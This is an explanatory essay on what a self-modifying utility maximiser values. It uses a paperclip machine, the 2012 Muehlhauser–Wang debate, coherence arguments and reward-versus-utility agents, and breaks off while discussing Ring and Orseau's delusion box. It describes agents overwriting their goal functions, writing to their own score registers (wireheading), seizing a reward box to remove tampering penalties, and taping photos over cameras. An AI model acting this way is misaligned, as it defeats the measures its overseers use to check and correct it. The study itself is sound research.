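# What a utility-maximising AI really values: its stored utility function, its score, or the goal it was built for

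## The question and an example machine

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. A utility maximiser is an agent (anything that chooses between actions, such as a person or a program) that takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. Economists and philosophers developed the idea as a theory of rational choice. AI researchers borrowed it to build programs and to model how a very capable program would behave.

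Unlike a person, a program may have a utility function written out as code at a known place in memory. If the program can edit its own memory, it can edit that function. This is one kind of self-modification, in which an agent changes its own code or data.

Suppose programmers store a function that counts paperclips, and build around it a program that looks for the actions that lead to the highest count. What does this program value for its own sake? The obvious answer is paperclips, but one could also hold that it values doing well by whatever function that part of its memory contains, that it values getting a high number, or that its real goal is whatever its makers built it to achieve. All four answers imply the same actions while the program leaves its memory alone and its makers want as many paperclips as they can get. Once the program can rewrite its own function, the answers imply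 different actions.

### Utility functions and the decision loop

Putting everything on one scale helps when goals conflict. In a talk on the Self-Aware Systems website, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described a chess program whose makers also want it to play checkers. Before each action, the program must decide which game to play and how much weight to give each. A list of goals alone does not help it decide, but a utility function does, because it gives every combination of chess and checkers a number.

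Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent also needs probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its article on expected utility, defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is the act, *u* is the utility function, and the sum runs over all outcomes *o*. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone deciding whether to give penicillin to their sister, who has pneumonia. The utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utility of giving it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 0.3, so a utility maximiser gives the drug. The utilities, 1 and 0, belong to outcomes,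 while the expected utilities, 0.9 and 0.3, belong to actions. Both are numbers, so they are easy to confuse, and the essay compares this confusion to a type error in a programming language.

A program that decides in this way runs a loop. It lists its available plans and uses its world model (its internal description of the world) to predict each plan's possible outcomes and their probabilities. It applies the utility function to each predicted outcome and averages the results for each plan. Then it carries out the plan with the highest average. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work, describes a paperclip maximiser this way. The program works out how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and searches for a policy that would produce many. No real system could do this exhaustively, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their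 length, but the loop is an adequate sketch of what "maximising a utility function" means.

An agent's choices depend on the order and spacing of its utilities, but not on their unit or zero point. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves all choices unchanged. A utility of 1,000,000 is therefore large or small only relative to other utilities from the same function.

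An "outcome" in this theory includes more than the immediate result. If curing the sister would lead to a black hole that swallows the Earth, her recovery and the black hole are one outcome with one utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's second *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an article on rivals to expected utility theory, states that, strictly speaking, the description of a consequence has to cover the entire world the decision-maker ends up in. For a program, that world includes its own memory. The definition therefore allows a utility function to rank outcomes by the paperclips in them or by what a certain memory cell contains.

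### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal, also called a terminal goal or fundamental value, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. For example, someone who wants chocolate pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket. If they then hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they take the keys out again, because they wanted them only as a means of getting chocolate.

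The loop stores final goals in the utility function. Instrumental goals are not stored separately; they arise from the agent's beliefs about what leads to what. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that they therefore change as soon as those beliefs change. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it to the sister, but would value her life as much as before.

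This separation lets one describe an agent that is very good at prediction and planning and has almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence, by which he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, could be combined with more or less any final goal. His examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that maximises paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls the paperclip maximiser a stock example of an agent with arbitrary and potentially dangerous final goals. Both papers also hold that such an agent would normally have an instrumental reason to protect its final goals from change.

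That last claim assumes that we know what the final goals are. For most purposes, it is enough to say that they are in the utility function. But this answer is ambiguous when the utility function is itself an object in the world that the agent can alter, because "the utility function" could then mean either the rule it now contains or the place in memory where the agent looks for a rule.

### The exchange of 2012

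This ambiguity came up in an online discussion in 2012, prompted by a debate by letter between Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a research non-profit, and Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University. They debated the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a range of abilities like a human's. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), they disagreed about goals, among other things. Muehlhauser followed Bostrom in expecting advanced AIs to preserve their final goals, while Wang expected the goals of any adaptive system to change with experience. Readers continued the argument in the comments.

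One of them took Muehlhauser's side and offered a numerical argument that a paperclip maximiser would not change its utility function. An opponent accepted the arithmetic but doubted that an agent that fully understood itself would stay a paperclip maximiser for ever, unless it also had a final goal of never changing its final goals. The two agreed that full self-understanding means knowing one's own implementation well enough to write it again from scratch.

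The opponent then put the case in symbols. Let F0 be the agent's current utility function and F1 a possible replacement. Replacing F0 with F1 scores very low under F0 but probably high under F1. An agent that could inspect its own code in detail could compare utility functions and adopt the one that yields the most "utilons" (units of utility) under its physical constraints. If paperclips are hard to come by and F1 is easy to satisfy, the agent swaps. Earlier in the thread, the same side had suggested that an agent might drop or adjust a goal that turned out to use a great many resources. On this account, humans do not swap goals in this way because they introspect badly, could not change their utility functions even if they wanted to, and have a final goal of leaving those functions alone. A machine might have none of these limits.

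The reply was that an agent with F0 aims to maximise F0, not to collect utilons. It will not maximise F0 by turning itself into something that maximises another function.

The opponent proposed a thought experiment in which an AI researcher watches two agents, each in its own simulated world. One cares mainly about paperclips, the other about things like exploration, jellyfish or black holes. The researcher has both utility functions and can calculate their values for any scenario. The opponent asked whether the researcher could tell which agent is happier on average. This matters to the opponent's case because an agent that chooses among utility functions needs a common measure of how well each one serves it. The other side replied that the agents might have nothing equivalent to happiness, and need not care about it if they did. The agent would value even a direct measure of utility only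 insofar as it reflected F0.

This topic's question comes from a remark in the same answer. The commenter wrote that it seemed "somewhat arbitrary" to pick "maximize the function stored in this location" as the AI's real fundamental value, because a proper utility maximiser would value maximising one specific function. If we can credit the agent with a more general aim behind that function, the commenter saw no reason to stop at this one. We could just as easily imagine the agent noticing that utility functions are hard to maximise and switching to caring about nothing, which would be easy to satisfy.

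Both sides could accept that F0 rates the swap low and F1 rates it high. They disagreed about which quantity the agent is trying to maximise, and the thread gives little help in deciding this because neither side wrote down the program it had in mind. The opponent pictured an agent that is separate from its utility function and can trade it for a better one. The other side pictured an agent that judges what is "better" only by the function it already has. A description such as "an AI with a paperclip utility function" fits either picture.

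### A machine with four options

A small example machine makes the differences easier to see. The example is original to this report.

The machine makes paperclips. Its memory cell U holds a function that counts them. After the machine has acted, it normally runs the function in U on the result and writes the number that comes out into a register, a small store that holds a single number. This number is the machine's score. The owners need 60 paperclips. They have no use for more, and each surplus clip costs them as much as a needed one is worth to them. The machine can write to U and to the register, its world model is accurate, and every option has a certain result, so expected utility and utility coincide. It has four options:

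- A: make 100 paperclips.
- B: make none, and overwrite U with a function that returns 1,000,000 whatever happens.
- C: make none, leave U as it is, and write 2,000,000 directly into the register, where the number stays.
- D: make 60 paperclips and stop.

The description deliberately leaves unspecified which quantity the machine compares when a plan would change U or the register. There are four ways to specify it, each a view of what the machine fundamentally values.

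On the *content reading*, the machine values what its present function ranks highly, which is paperclips, so the value of an outcome is the number of clips in it. On the *location reading*, it values doing well by whatever function the cell U will hold, so the function in U once the option is complete determines the value of the outcome. On the *score reading*, it values a high number in the register, however the number gets there. On the *purpose reading*, it values the goal its designers built it to serve, which here is the owners' supply of clips. An outcome gains one point for each needed clip and loses one for each surplus clip.

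| Reading | A: make 100 clips | B: overwrite U | C: write into the register | D: make 60 and stop | Best option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|:---:|
| Content | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | A |
| Location | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 60 | B |
| Score | 100 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 60 | C |
| Purpose | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 | D |

Most of the entries are simple counts, but a few need explaining. Option B gets 1,000,000 on the location reading because the new function returns that number for every outcome, even one with no clips. It gets the same on the score reading because the machine then runs the new function and writes the result into the register. Option C gets 0 on the location reading because the cell U still holds the clip counter and there are no clips to count. It ranks first on the score reading and is a plain case of wireheading, which means raising the score by tampering with it instead of bringing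 about what it was meant to measure. Option A gets 20 on the purpose reading, which is 60 needed clips minus 40 surplus ones.

Each reading picks a different option, and each counts as a utility function in the sense defined above, because it assigns a number to a complete outcome, including the contents of memory. The sizes of the numbers do not favour any reading. The 2,000,000 in the score row and the 100 in the content row are on different scales, and multiplying a whole row by a thousand would not change which option is best in it. The location row is unusual because it combines the outputs of two functions. Its 100 comes from the clip counter and its 1,000,000 from the replacement, so comparing them treats them as amounts of the same thing. The commenter who wanted the agent to choose between F0 and F1 by counting utilons made the same kind of comparison.

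## Whether a utility function is the same thing as a goal

Each of the four readings of the example machine is a utility function, so knowing that the machine maximises a utility function does not settle what its goal is. The term "utility function" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a summary of an agent's choices, a real psychological state that produces those choices, or a piece of code.

Three imaginary machines show that storing a utility function is different from behaving as if maximising it. A planner stores a utility function that counts paperclips and uses it to choose its actions. A rule-follower has no such function, only a long list of instructions, such as "if there is wire in the tray, bend it", which happen to produce the planner's action in every situation. A sweeper stores the same function as the planner, but in a file that no other part of its program reads, and it sweeps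 the floor.

Someone who only watched the planner and the rule-follower would describe their behaviour with the same function, the number of clips. That function exists as code in the planner and in the sweeper, though the sweeper's behaviour has nothing to do with clips. The psychological sense is harder to apply to machines, but it requires at least an inner state that helps produce the choices. The planner's counter might meet this requirement, but the sweeper's doesn't.

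### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known argument that rational agents have utility functions is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The AI researcher Abram Demski lists the four conditions, or axioms, that the preferences have to meet. In plain words they are:

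- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B in its eyes.
- Independence: replacing one prize in a lottery with a prize the agent likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse for it, and replacing it with a worse prize never makes it better.

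If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a function *u* that assigns a number to each outcome such that, for any lotteries L and M:

the agent prefers L to M ⇔ EU(L) > EU(M)

Here EU is expected utility, calculated with *u*. Any other function *u′* that represents the same preferences in this way has the form *u′* = *au* + *b*, with *a* > 0, so it differs from *u* only in its unit and zero point.

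The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how utilities get their numerical values. Suppose a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok. This ranking fixes only the order of the three utilities. To find the distances between them, we offer the traveller lotteries between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and find the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose that chance is 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok must have 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4, and the two scales are related by u′ = 4u + 1.

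Every number in this procedure comes from the traveller's preferences, without any knowledge of how the traveller formed them. The traveller may have compared air fares or followed a habit, and need not have the figure 3/4 stored in their mind. The theorem therefore shows that a function can represent the preferences, but not what produces them.

We need another premise to conclude from this that the agent really has those utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility calls it the Reality Condition. Under this condition, anyone we can represent as having certain probabilities and utilities does have them. Several philosophers reject it, partly because an agent we can represent as maximising expected utility can also be represented as failing to maximise it, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

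Two programs can always make the same choices while storing different functions. One could store *u* and pick the plan with the highest average, while the other stores −*u* as a measure of loss and picks the plan with the lowest average. Each clip raises the number in the first program and lowers it in the second. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses more elaborate cases, in which different versions of the theory determine the same preferences but are not all psychologically equivalent.

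The uniqueness result is also a reason not to compare "utilons" from F0 and F1, because preferences do not supply a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about people. Two travellers might rank the cities identically and both be indifferent at 3/4, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option.

Stored code is different, because a program can compare any two numbers. Suppose one function counts clips and another counts thousandths of a clip, so for 60 clips the first returns 60 and the second returns 60,000. Both represent the same preferences, but a program that adopted whichever stored function returned the larger number would replace the first with the second, only because of the units each one uses.

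### Behaviourist and mentalist interpretations

Whether people's utilities are anything more than a summary of their preferences is an old dispute. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) contrasts two positions. Most philosophers take the mentalistic one, on which utilities and credences (degrees of belief) are psychologically real. On the behaviouristic one, common among economists, they merely represent the agent's preferences. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) compares the mentalist's view of preferences and beliefs to a physicist's view of electrons, in that both are taken to exist even though we cannot observe them directly.

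Strict behaviourists also reduce preference to choice. For them, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means roughly that they do or would choose tea when offered both. Completeness is then easy to satisfy because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if an agent has to choose one way or the other, its choices will compare every pair of options it meets. Completeness is much more doubtful if a preference is a judgement, because someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

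Mentalism is attractive mainly because it lets preferences explain choices. Suppose the example machine turns down the chance to overwrite its clip counter, and its owners ask why. "Because it prefers making clips" identifies the cause if the preference is a state inside the machine that led to the refusal. If the preference is only a redescription of what the machine does and would do, the answer places the refusal in a wider pattern without identifying its cause.

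Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, nevertheless sides with the economists. Everyday explanations of action cite broad desires, such as wanting coffee. The preferences in decision theory are about much more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for a flatmate. She finds it implausible that people have a separate mental attitude to each of these, even when they act intentionally and for reasons. A behavioural interpretation doesn't require such attitudes, and it lets researchers apply the same theory to people who act on habit or impulse, and to rats and pigeons, without first settling how they make decisions.

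This argument is persuasive about people but weaker against a program that runs the decision loop. The planner assigns a number to each detailed outcome it predicts, so it is reasonable to say that it makes fine-grained evaluations. The rule-follower assigns no such numbers, but because it behaves identically to the planner, a behaviourist has to give both the same utility function.

Okasha concludes that the right interpretation depends on the purpose. He thinks mentalism is preferable for describing agents, but that a theory of how agents ought to choose needs the behaviouristic interpretation. The second claim may be right, because if utility existed independently of preferences, we would need some further reason to maximise its average. If it is a summary of preferences that obey the axioms, an agent with those preferences already favours the option with the highest average.

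What a self-modifying program values is a descriptive question about what the program will do when a plan would change its own memory, and which part of its design is responsible. A summary of the program's behaviour that covered such plans would answer the first part, but only for someone who already knew how the program would act.

### Any behaviour maximises some function

The distinction between summary and cause matters most in a debate about whether very capable AI systems must have goals. The debate starts from a standard argument that preferences should be transitive. Suppose someone prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If they had a ticket to Amsterdam, they would swap it for Bangkok, swap that for Cardiff, and then pay a little to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. They would end up with the ticket they started with and less money. Philosophers call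 this a money pump, and AI researchers call this kind of reasoning a coherence argument.

Some people argue that a very capable AI would not let anyone exploit it in this way, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser. They conclude that it would pursue some goal, perhaps doing us great harm. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to this last step, using a construction that represents any behaviour as utility maximisation.

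Call the agent's complete rule for acting its policy, so that the policy determines what the agent does after any sequence of events. A history is one whole sequence of observations and actions. Define a utility function over histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

Any policy maximises expected utility under a utility function that assigns 1 to the histories in which the agent follows that policy and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, and no alternative can do better. Even a robot whose motor jerks its arm to the left every second, regardless of what happens around it, is a perfect utility maximiser under such a function.

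The definition has to cover whole histories, because an agent that earned one point for each correct action might gain by disobeying once to last longer. Suppose a policy has the agent switch itself off as its third action. The agent would earn three points by obeying, but nine by skipping the switch-off and then following the policy through step ten.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, restates his argument that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

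According to the reply, the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between goal-directed behaviour and von Neumann-Morgenstern coherence. To write down U, one must already know what the robot does in every situation, so U can't help anyone predict its behaviour. "It maximises paperclips" is a far more useful description of the planner because it implies, for example, that the planner will look for another supplier if its wire runs out.

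One way to defend the inference from coherence to goals is to restrict which utility functions count. Suppose utility may depend only on the final state of the world, and that state contains no record of how it came about. If more money is better, no such function justifies the traveller's round of trades, which starts and ends with an Amsterdam ticket but leaves the traveller with less money. A utility function over histories can justify the trades by giving the highest utility to going round in circles.

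It is hard to find a restriction that excludes such functions and keeps the ones we care about. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online post that separates several claims people make with the term, tries three. The first requires utility functions to be simple, but human values are complicated. The second requires them to be about states of the world, but people care about the world's whole history and would prevent past suffering if they could. The third requires them to make sense to a human, but an AI that extrapolated the values of an octopus might have values alien to us.

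The axioms raise the same difficulty. Someone accused of intransitive preferences can often reply that the options were not the same each time. They might say that Amsterdam when the alternative was Bangkok is a different option from Amsterdam when the alternative was Cardiff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a principled version of this reply to the philosopher John Broome, who holds that if the context affects how an agent perceives an option, the description of the option should include it. But the more finely we describe outcomes, the less behaviour the axioms rule out, and with fine enough descriptions no sequence of choices violates transitivity.

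A different response gives up the claim that coherence logically requires goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which she defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a pressure could arise in practice if developers grade a system on the results it achieves. They will tend to weed out versions that trade in circles, since these waste resources that other versions put to use. But then the pressure comes largely from the developers' concern with results, which isn't part of the theorem.

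People also disagree about how much the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has to do with coherence. One participant in the same discussion argued that only two of its axioms are real coherence conditions, and neither involves probability. The theorem takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given, whereas other theorems derive an agent's probabilities from its choices. Another participant replied that independence is a coherence condition too, and that comparing bets on other events with bets on fair coins reveals an agent's probabilities for those events. More relevant here, the first participant noted that even the other theorems show only that an agent must act *as if* it worked out probabilities and then maximised expected value. Its internal design need not have separate parts for the two jobs.

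Shah's argument does not show that a program with an explicit, working utility function lacks a goal. Unlike the robot with the jerking arm, another robot might store a count of its leftward jerks and plan to make the count as high as possible. On an ordinary day the two would look the same. But if its motor wore out, the planning robot would repair it, and it might stock spare batteries beforehand. The simpler robot would just stop. Each maximises a different utility function in the summary sense, but only the planning robot has anything we would normally call a goal. The later section on evidence covers how far an outsider could tell them apart.

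### Goals compared with rankings

A program's explicit utility function and its recognisable goal need not be equivalent. A goal can be a condition to satisfy, such as having at least 60 clips by Friday, which divides outcomes into those that meet it and those that don't. A utility function ranks every outcome and also determines which risks are worth taking.

Suppose a workshop can choose between a safe plan that makes 59 clips for certain and a risky plan with a 50% chance of making 100 clips and a 50% chance of making none. The table shows each plan's expected utility under four utility functions, where *n* is the number of clips.

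| Goal in words | Utility function | Safe plan | Risky plan | Choice |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| At least 60 clips | 1 if n is 60 or more, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Risky |
| At least 60 clips | n, but never more than 60 | 59 | 30 | Safe |
| As many clips as possible | n | 59 | 50 | Safe |
| As many clips as possible | n² | 3,481 | 5,000 | Risky |

The top two rows show two ways to convert a goal into a utility function. Both functions give their highest value to exactly the outcomes that meet the goal, but they differ in how much value they give to outcomes that miss it. The all-or-nothing function gives 59 clips the same value as none, so any chance of reaching 60 is better than a certain 59. The capped count gives 59 nearly as much value as 60. The goal doesn't specify how bad it is to miss, so whoever writes the function has to decide.

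The conversion can also remove a stopping point. A person who wants 60 good clips might make 60, check them and stop. Suppose instead that an agent uses the all-or-nothing function, each clip has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, and the agent cannot inspect them. With 60 clips, the chance that at least 60 are good is 0.99^60, or about 55%. With 61 it is about 88%, and with 62 about 98%. If there is no penalty for extra clips, making one more is always better, because it raises the probability that the agent has met the condition. The increases soon become tiny, but the probability never reaches 1.

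The bottom two rows show that information can also be lost when a utility function is put into words as a goal. The natural way to state the function *n* is "make as many clips as possible". That goal ranks outcomes but doesn't specify how much better one is than another, so it fits n² equally well, which also increases with the number of clips. The two functions lead to the same choices when every plan has a certain result. They can lead to different choices under risk, because n² makes the hundredth clip worth far more than the first, and no choice of *a* and *b* turns one function into the other.

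"A paperclip maximiser" is an incomplete specification, even setting aside self-modification. It leaves out the agent's attitude to risk and, if the agent also cared about something else, how much of that it would give up for clips. People's goals are often incomplete in these ways without causing much trouble, because people can settle a trade-off when it comes up. A program that runs the decision loop, however, needs a number for every outcome it compares.

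### Two copies of one program

Two agents can also have the same code but different goals, because the code can refer to whichever agent is running it. Suppose a programmer writes an agent with the goal "gain resources" and starts two copies, Left and Right, in the same environment. Although their source code is identical, each works towards a world in which it holds the resources itself.

Suppose there are 10 tonnes of ore to divide between Left and Right. If Left gets 7 tonnes and Right gets 3, the outcome has a utility of 7 for Left and 3 for Right. So if a utility function is a rule that assigns numbers to states of the world, the copies have different utility functions. Here the functions are also opposed, because more ore for one copy means less for the other.

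This is because the stored code contains a term that works like the word "I". "The resources I control" refers to different ore depending on which copy runs the code. The programmer wrote a rule that takes two inputs, a world and an agent in it, and the rule ranks worlds only once the agent is specified. We could say that the copies share a utility function over pairs of worlds and agents. Then copies with the same code would have the same utility function, but they would not necessarily want the same world.

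This does not happen with a function that counts all the clips in the world. Two copies of that program rank worlds identically, so neither has a reason to prefer making the clips itself. The four readings of the example machine differ in the same way, since a preference for a high number in *my* register refers to the agent and a preference for clips does not. Two copies of a machine that valued its own score would each prefer a high number in a different register. Reading the code is therefore not always enough to know what state of the world an agent is working towards. One also has to know what the code's terms refer to, which is seriously difficult when the program can edit its own memory.

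### Goals that change with experience

So far the stored function has stayed fixed while its interpretation varied. Pei Wang rejected this picture in his 2012 dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, where the two defined intelligence differently. Muehlhauser defined it as the capacity to use resources efficiently to optimise the world according to one's preferences, so his definition already includes preferences for the agent to serve. Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and this insufficiency limits how well any agent can work out what would serve its preferences.

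On Wang's account, the goals a system actively pursues change with experience because it uses its beliefs to derive new goals from old ones. Those beliefs may be wrong or incomplete, so the derived goals may not follow logically from the initial ones and can conflict. Designers can choose any initial goals, and their choice matters, but Wang thought it a mistake to assume that those goals will always dominate the system's decisions. To control the goals fully, designers would have to control everything the system experiences. Wang wrote that a system in which all these things were fixed might be safe but would not be intelligent. He also considered such control impossible in practice, so he expected that making an AI safe would mainly be a matter of educating it, as one educates a child.

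Muehlhauser agreed with this for instrumental goals, but maintained Bostrom's view that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it keeps them. Wang had said earlier that he could not access Bostrom's paper, and guessed that it relied on additional assumptions. Neither man had changed his position by the end of the dialogue.

Much of the disagreement is about how the system stores its goals. Suppose a machine that makes wire paperclips derives the goal of collecting wire, and its owners then switch to plastic clips. If the machine runs the decision loop, it stops collecting wire as soon as it learns of the switch, and Muehlhauser's distinction fits it well. But a system with limited time can't trace every goal back to its origin before each action. It might store "collect wire" as a goal in its own right and strengthen that goal with each success. It could then keep collecting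 wire long after wire stopped being useful, and the original goal might hardly affect what it does. Calling its wire-collecting instrumental would describe how the goal arose rather than how it now works.

Bostrom's reason for preserving final goals assumes an agent that can identify them and judges a proposed change by how well it serves them. In Wang's kind of system, the goals drift as a side effect of learning, without anyone needing to propose a change. By the time the system could review the result, it may be judging by its derived goals. Muehlhauser could answer that a sufficiently capable system would foresee the drift and guard against it. That is plausible if the original goals still guide the system when it becomes that capable, but whether they do is the point in dispute.

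Wang's claim is about the states that actually direct the system's behaviour. It isn't refuted by saying that the system had one fixed utility function all along, which gave its highest value to this sequence of changing goals. Such a function always exists, by the same construction that makes the jerking robot a maximiser. The example machine keeps its function in a single cell. While that function stays in place, new experience can change the machine's plans without changing what it counts. The machine can lose the clip counter only if something writes to the cell, and the machine itself can do that.

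## Whether the agent values its score or the world

The example machine can also get a high score without touching its clip counter, by writing 2,000,000 directly into the register (option C). This is its best option if it values its score, but worthless if it values clips.

This is wireheading, which takes its name from an experiment on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recalls that the rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. One could say that the rats lost interest in food, or that they had only ever wanted its effect on that part of the brain and had now found a quicker way to get it. Both descriptions could also apply to a machine that stops making clips and writes to its register.

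### Reward agents and utility agents

In reinforcement learning, designers give a program a numerical reward for good results, and the program learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Theorists often study an idealised reward agent, which predicts the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest average. (Training a program with rewards need not produce an agent that plans like this.) Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the reward agent with a utility agent, which evaluates states of the world directly. In slightly simplified notation, the two agents give an action *a* these values:

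V_reward(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

V_utility(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

Here *s* is a state of the world, *r* is a reward the agent might observe in that state, and the probabilities are the agent's beliefs. The top sum runs over all states and rewards, and the bottom one over all states.

Their running example is a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Suppose draws are impossible and the program expects to win with probability 0.8 if it plays on. A reward agent values playing on at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A utility agent whose function assigns 1 to won boards and −1 to lost ones gives it the same value, and the two would play identical chess as long as they couldn't rewire their sensors. Now suppose the program could lose the game while rewiring its sensor to always report 1. The reward agent values this plan at 1, and the utility agent values it at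 −1.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation. Each state combined one of five situations in the world with one of four sensor conditions: accurate, reversed, jammed at the lowest reward of −3, or jammed at the highest reward of 3. The reward agent could move to any state and predict what the sensor would report there, and it always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The result therefore confirms what the formula implies, but it does not show how easily a real system would find such a shortcut.

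The names "reward agent" and "utility agent" are a little misleading, because a reward agent has a utility function too. If *u(s)* is the average reward the agent expects its sensor to report in state *s*, the bottom formula gives every action the same value as the top one. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter describe a utility agent of this kind. Its utility function returns the reading of its sensor, so it tampers as readily as any reward agent.

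To exclude such cases, they divide each state into the sensor's condition and everything else. A utility agent has no incentive to tamper with the sensor as an end in itself if its utility function depends only on everything else. If the sensor's condition can change a state's utility by at most a small amount, jamming an honest sensor can gain the agent at most that amount. The score reading and the content reading of the example machine differ on which part of a state its utility function responds to.

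### Moving the evaluation inside the agent

Hibbard reports Daniel Dewey's 2011 argument that reward agents that people design will alter their environment to get rewards, whether or not this achieves what the designers wanted.

Suppose the designers build a box that watches the factory and sends the agent a number, its reward, for each clip. The agent learns that making clips causes the box to send high numbers, so it makes clips. But the box is a physical object, and a sufficiently capable agent will also learn how it works. If changing a wire inside the box brings higher numbers than making clips does, the agent will change the wire. A better world model makes this more likely because it lets the agent predict the effect of the change more accurately.

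The designers might program the box to send a large negative number whenever it detects tampering. This would deter an agent that expected the box to catch it in time. But the penalty comes from the same box, so an agent that could take control of the box quickly enough would remove the penalty.

Dewey proposed an alternative that has no reward box. His agent applies a fixed function *U* to its own history, meaning the sequence of its actions and observations:

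V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

The sum runs over the possible histories *h*. Suppose the agent considers rewiring a meter to display a large number. The reading matters to the agent only if *U* assigns high values to histories with that reading. As long as *U* stays in place, the agent gains nothing by seizing a reward device, because no such device exists.

This removes one target for tampering but may leave another. If *U* counts the clips visible in the agent's camera image, the agent can tape a photograph of a thousand clips over the lens. Because *h* includes actions, *U* could in principle give a low rank to any history in which the agent tapes something over the lens. But the designers would need to foresee every such trick or find a general way to describe them. The forum post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* raises a similar worry about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises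 a reward contained in its input. AIXI can optimise only the input it receives, not parts of the world it can't observe, so it would tamper with its input channel if given the chance.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem in a more general form. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and changes the agent's observations according to a program the agent supplies. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged. They asked which of four kinds of agent would choose to deceive themselves with it.

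| Agent | What gives it utility | Constant use of the box? |
|---|---|:---:|
| Reward agent | A high reward signal | Yes |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that meet a set condition, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeker | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | No |

The reward agent sets the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. At first it may doubt that the box exists, so let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let *m* be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × m + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without the box. The first is greater when P > 1/(2 − m). If *m* is 0.5, the agent will therefore use the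 box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, if not before. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is sure enough.

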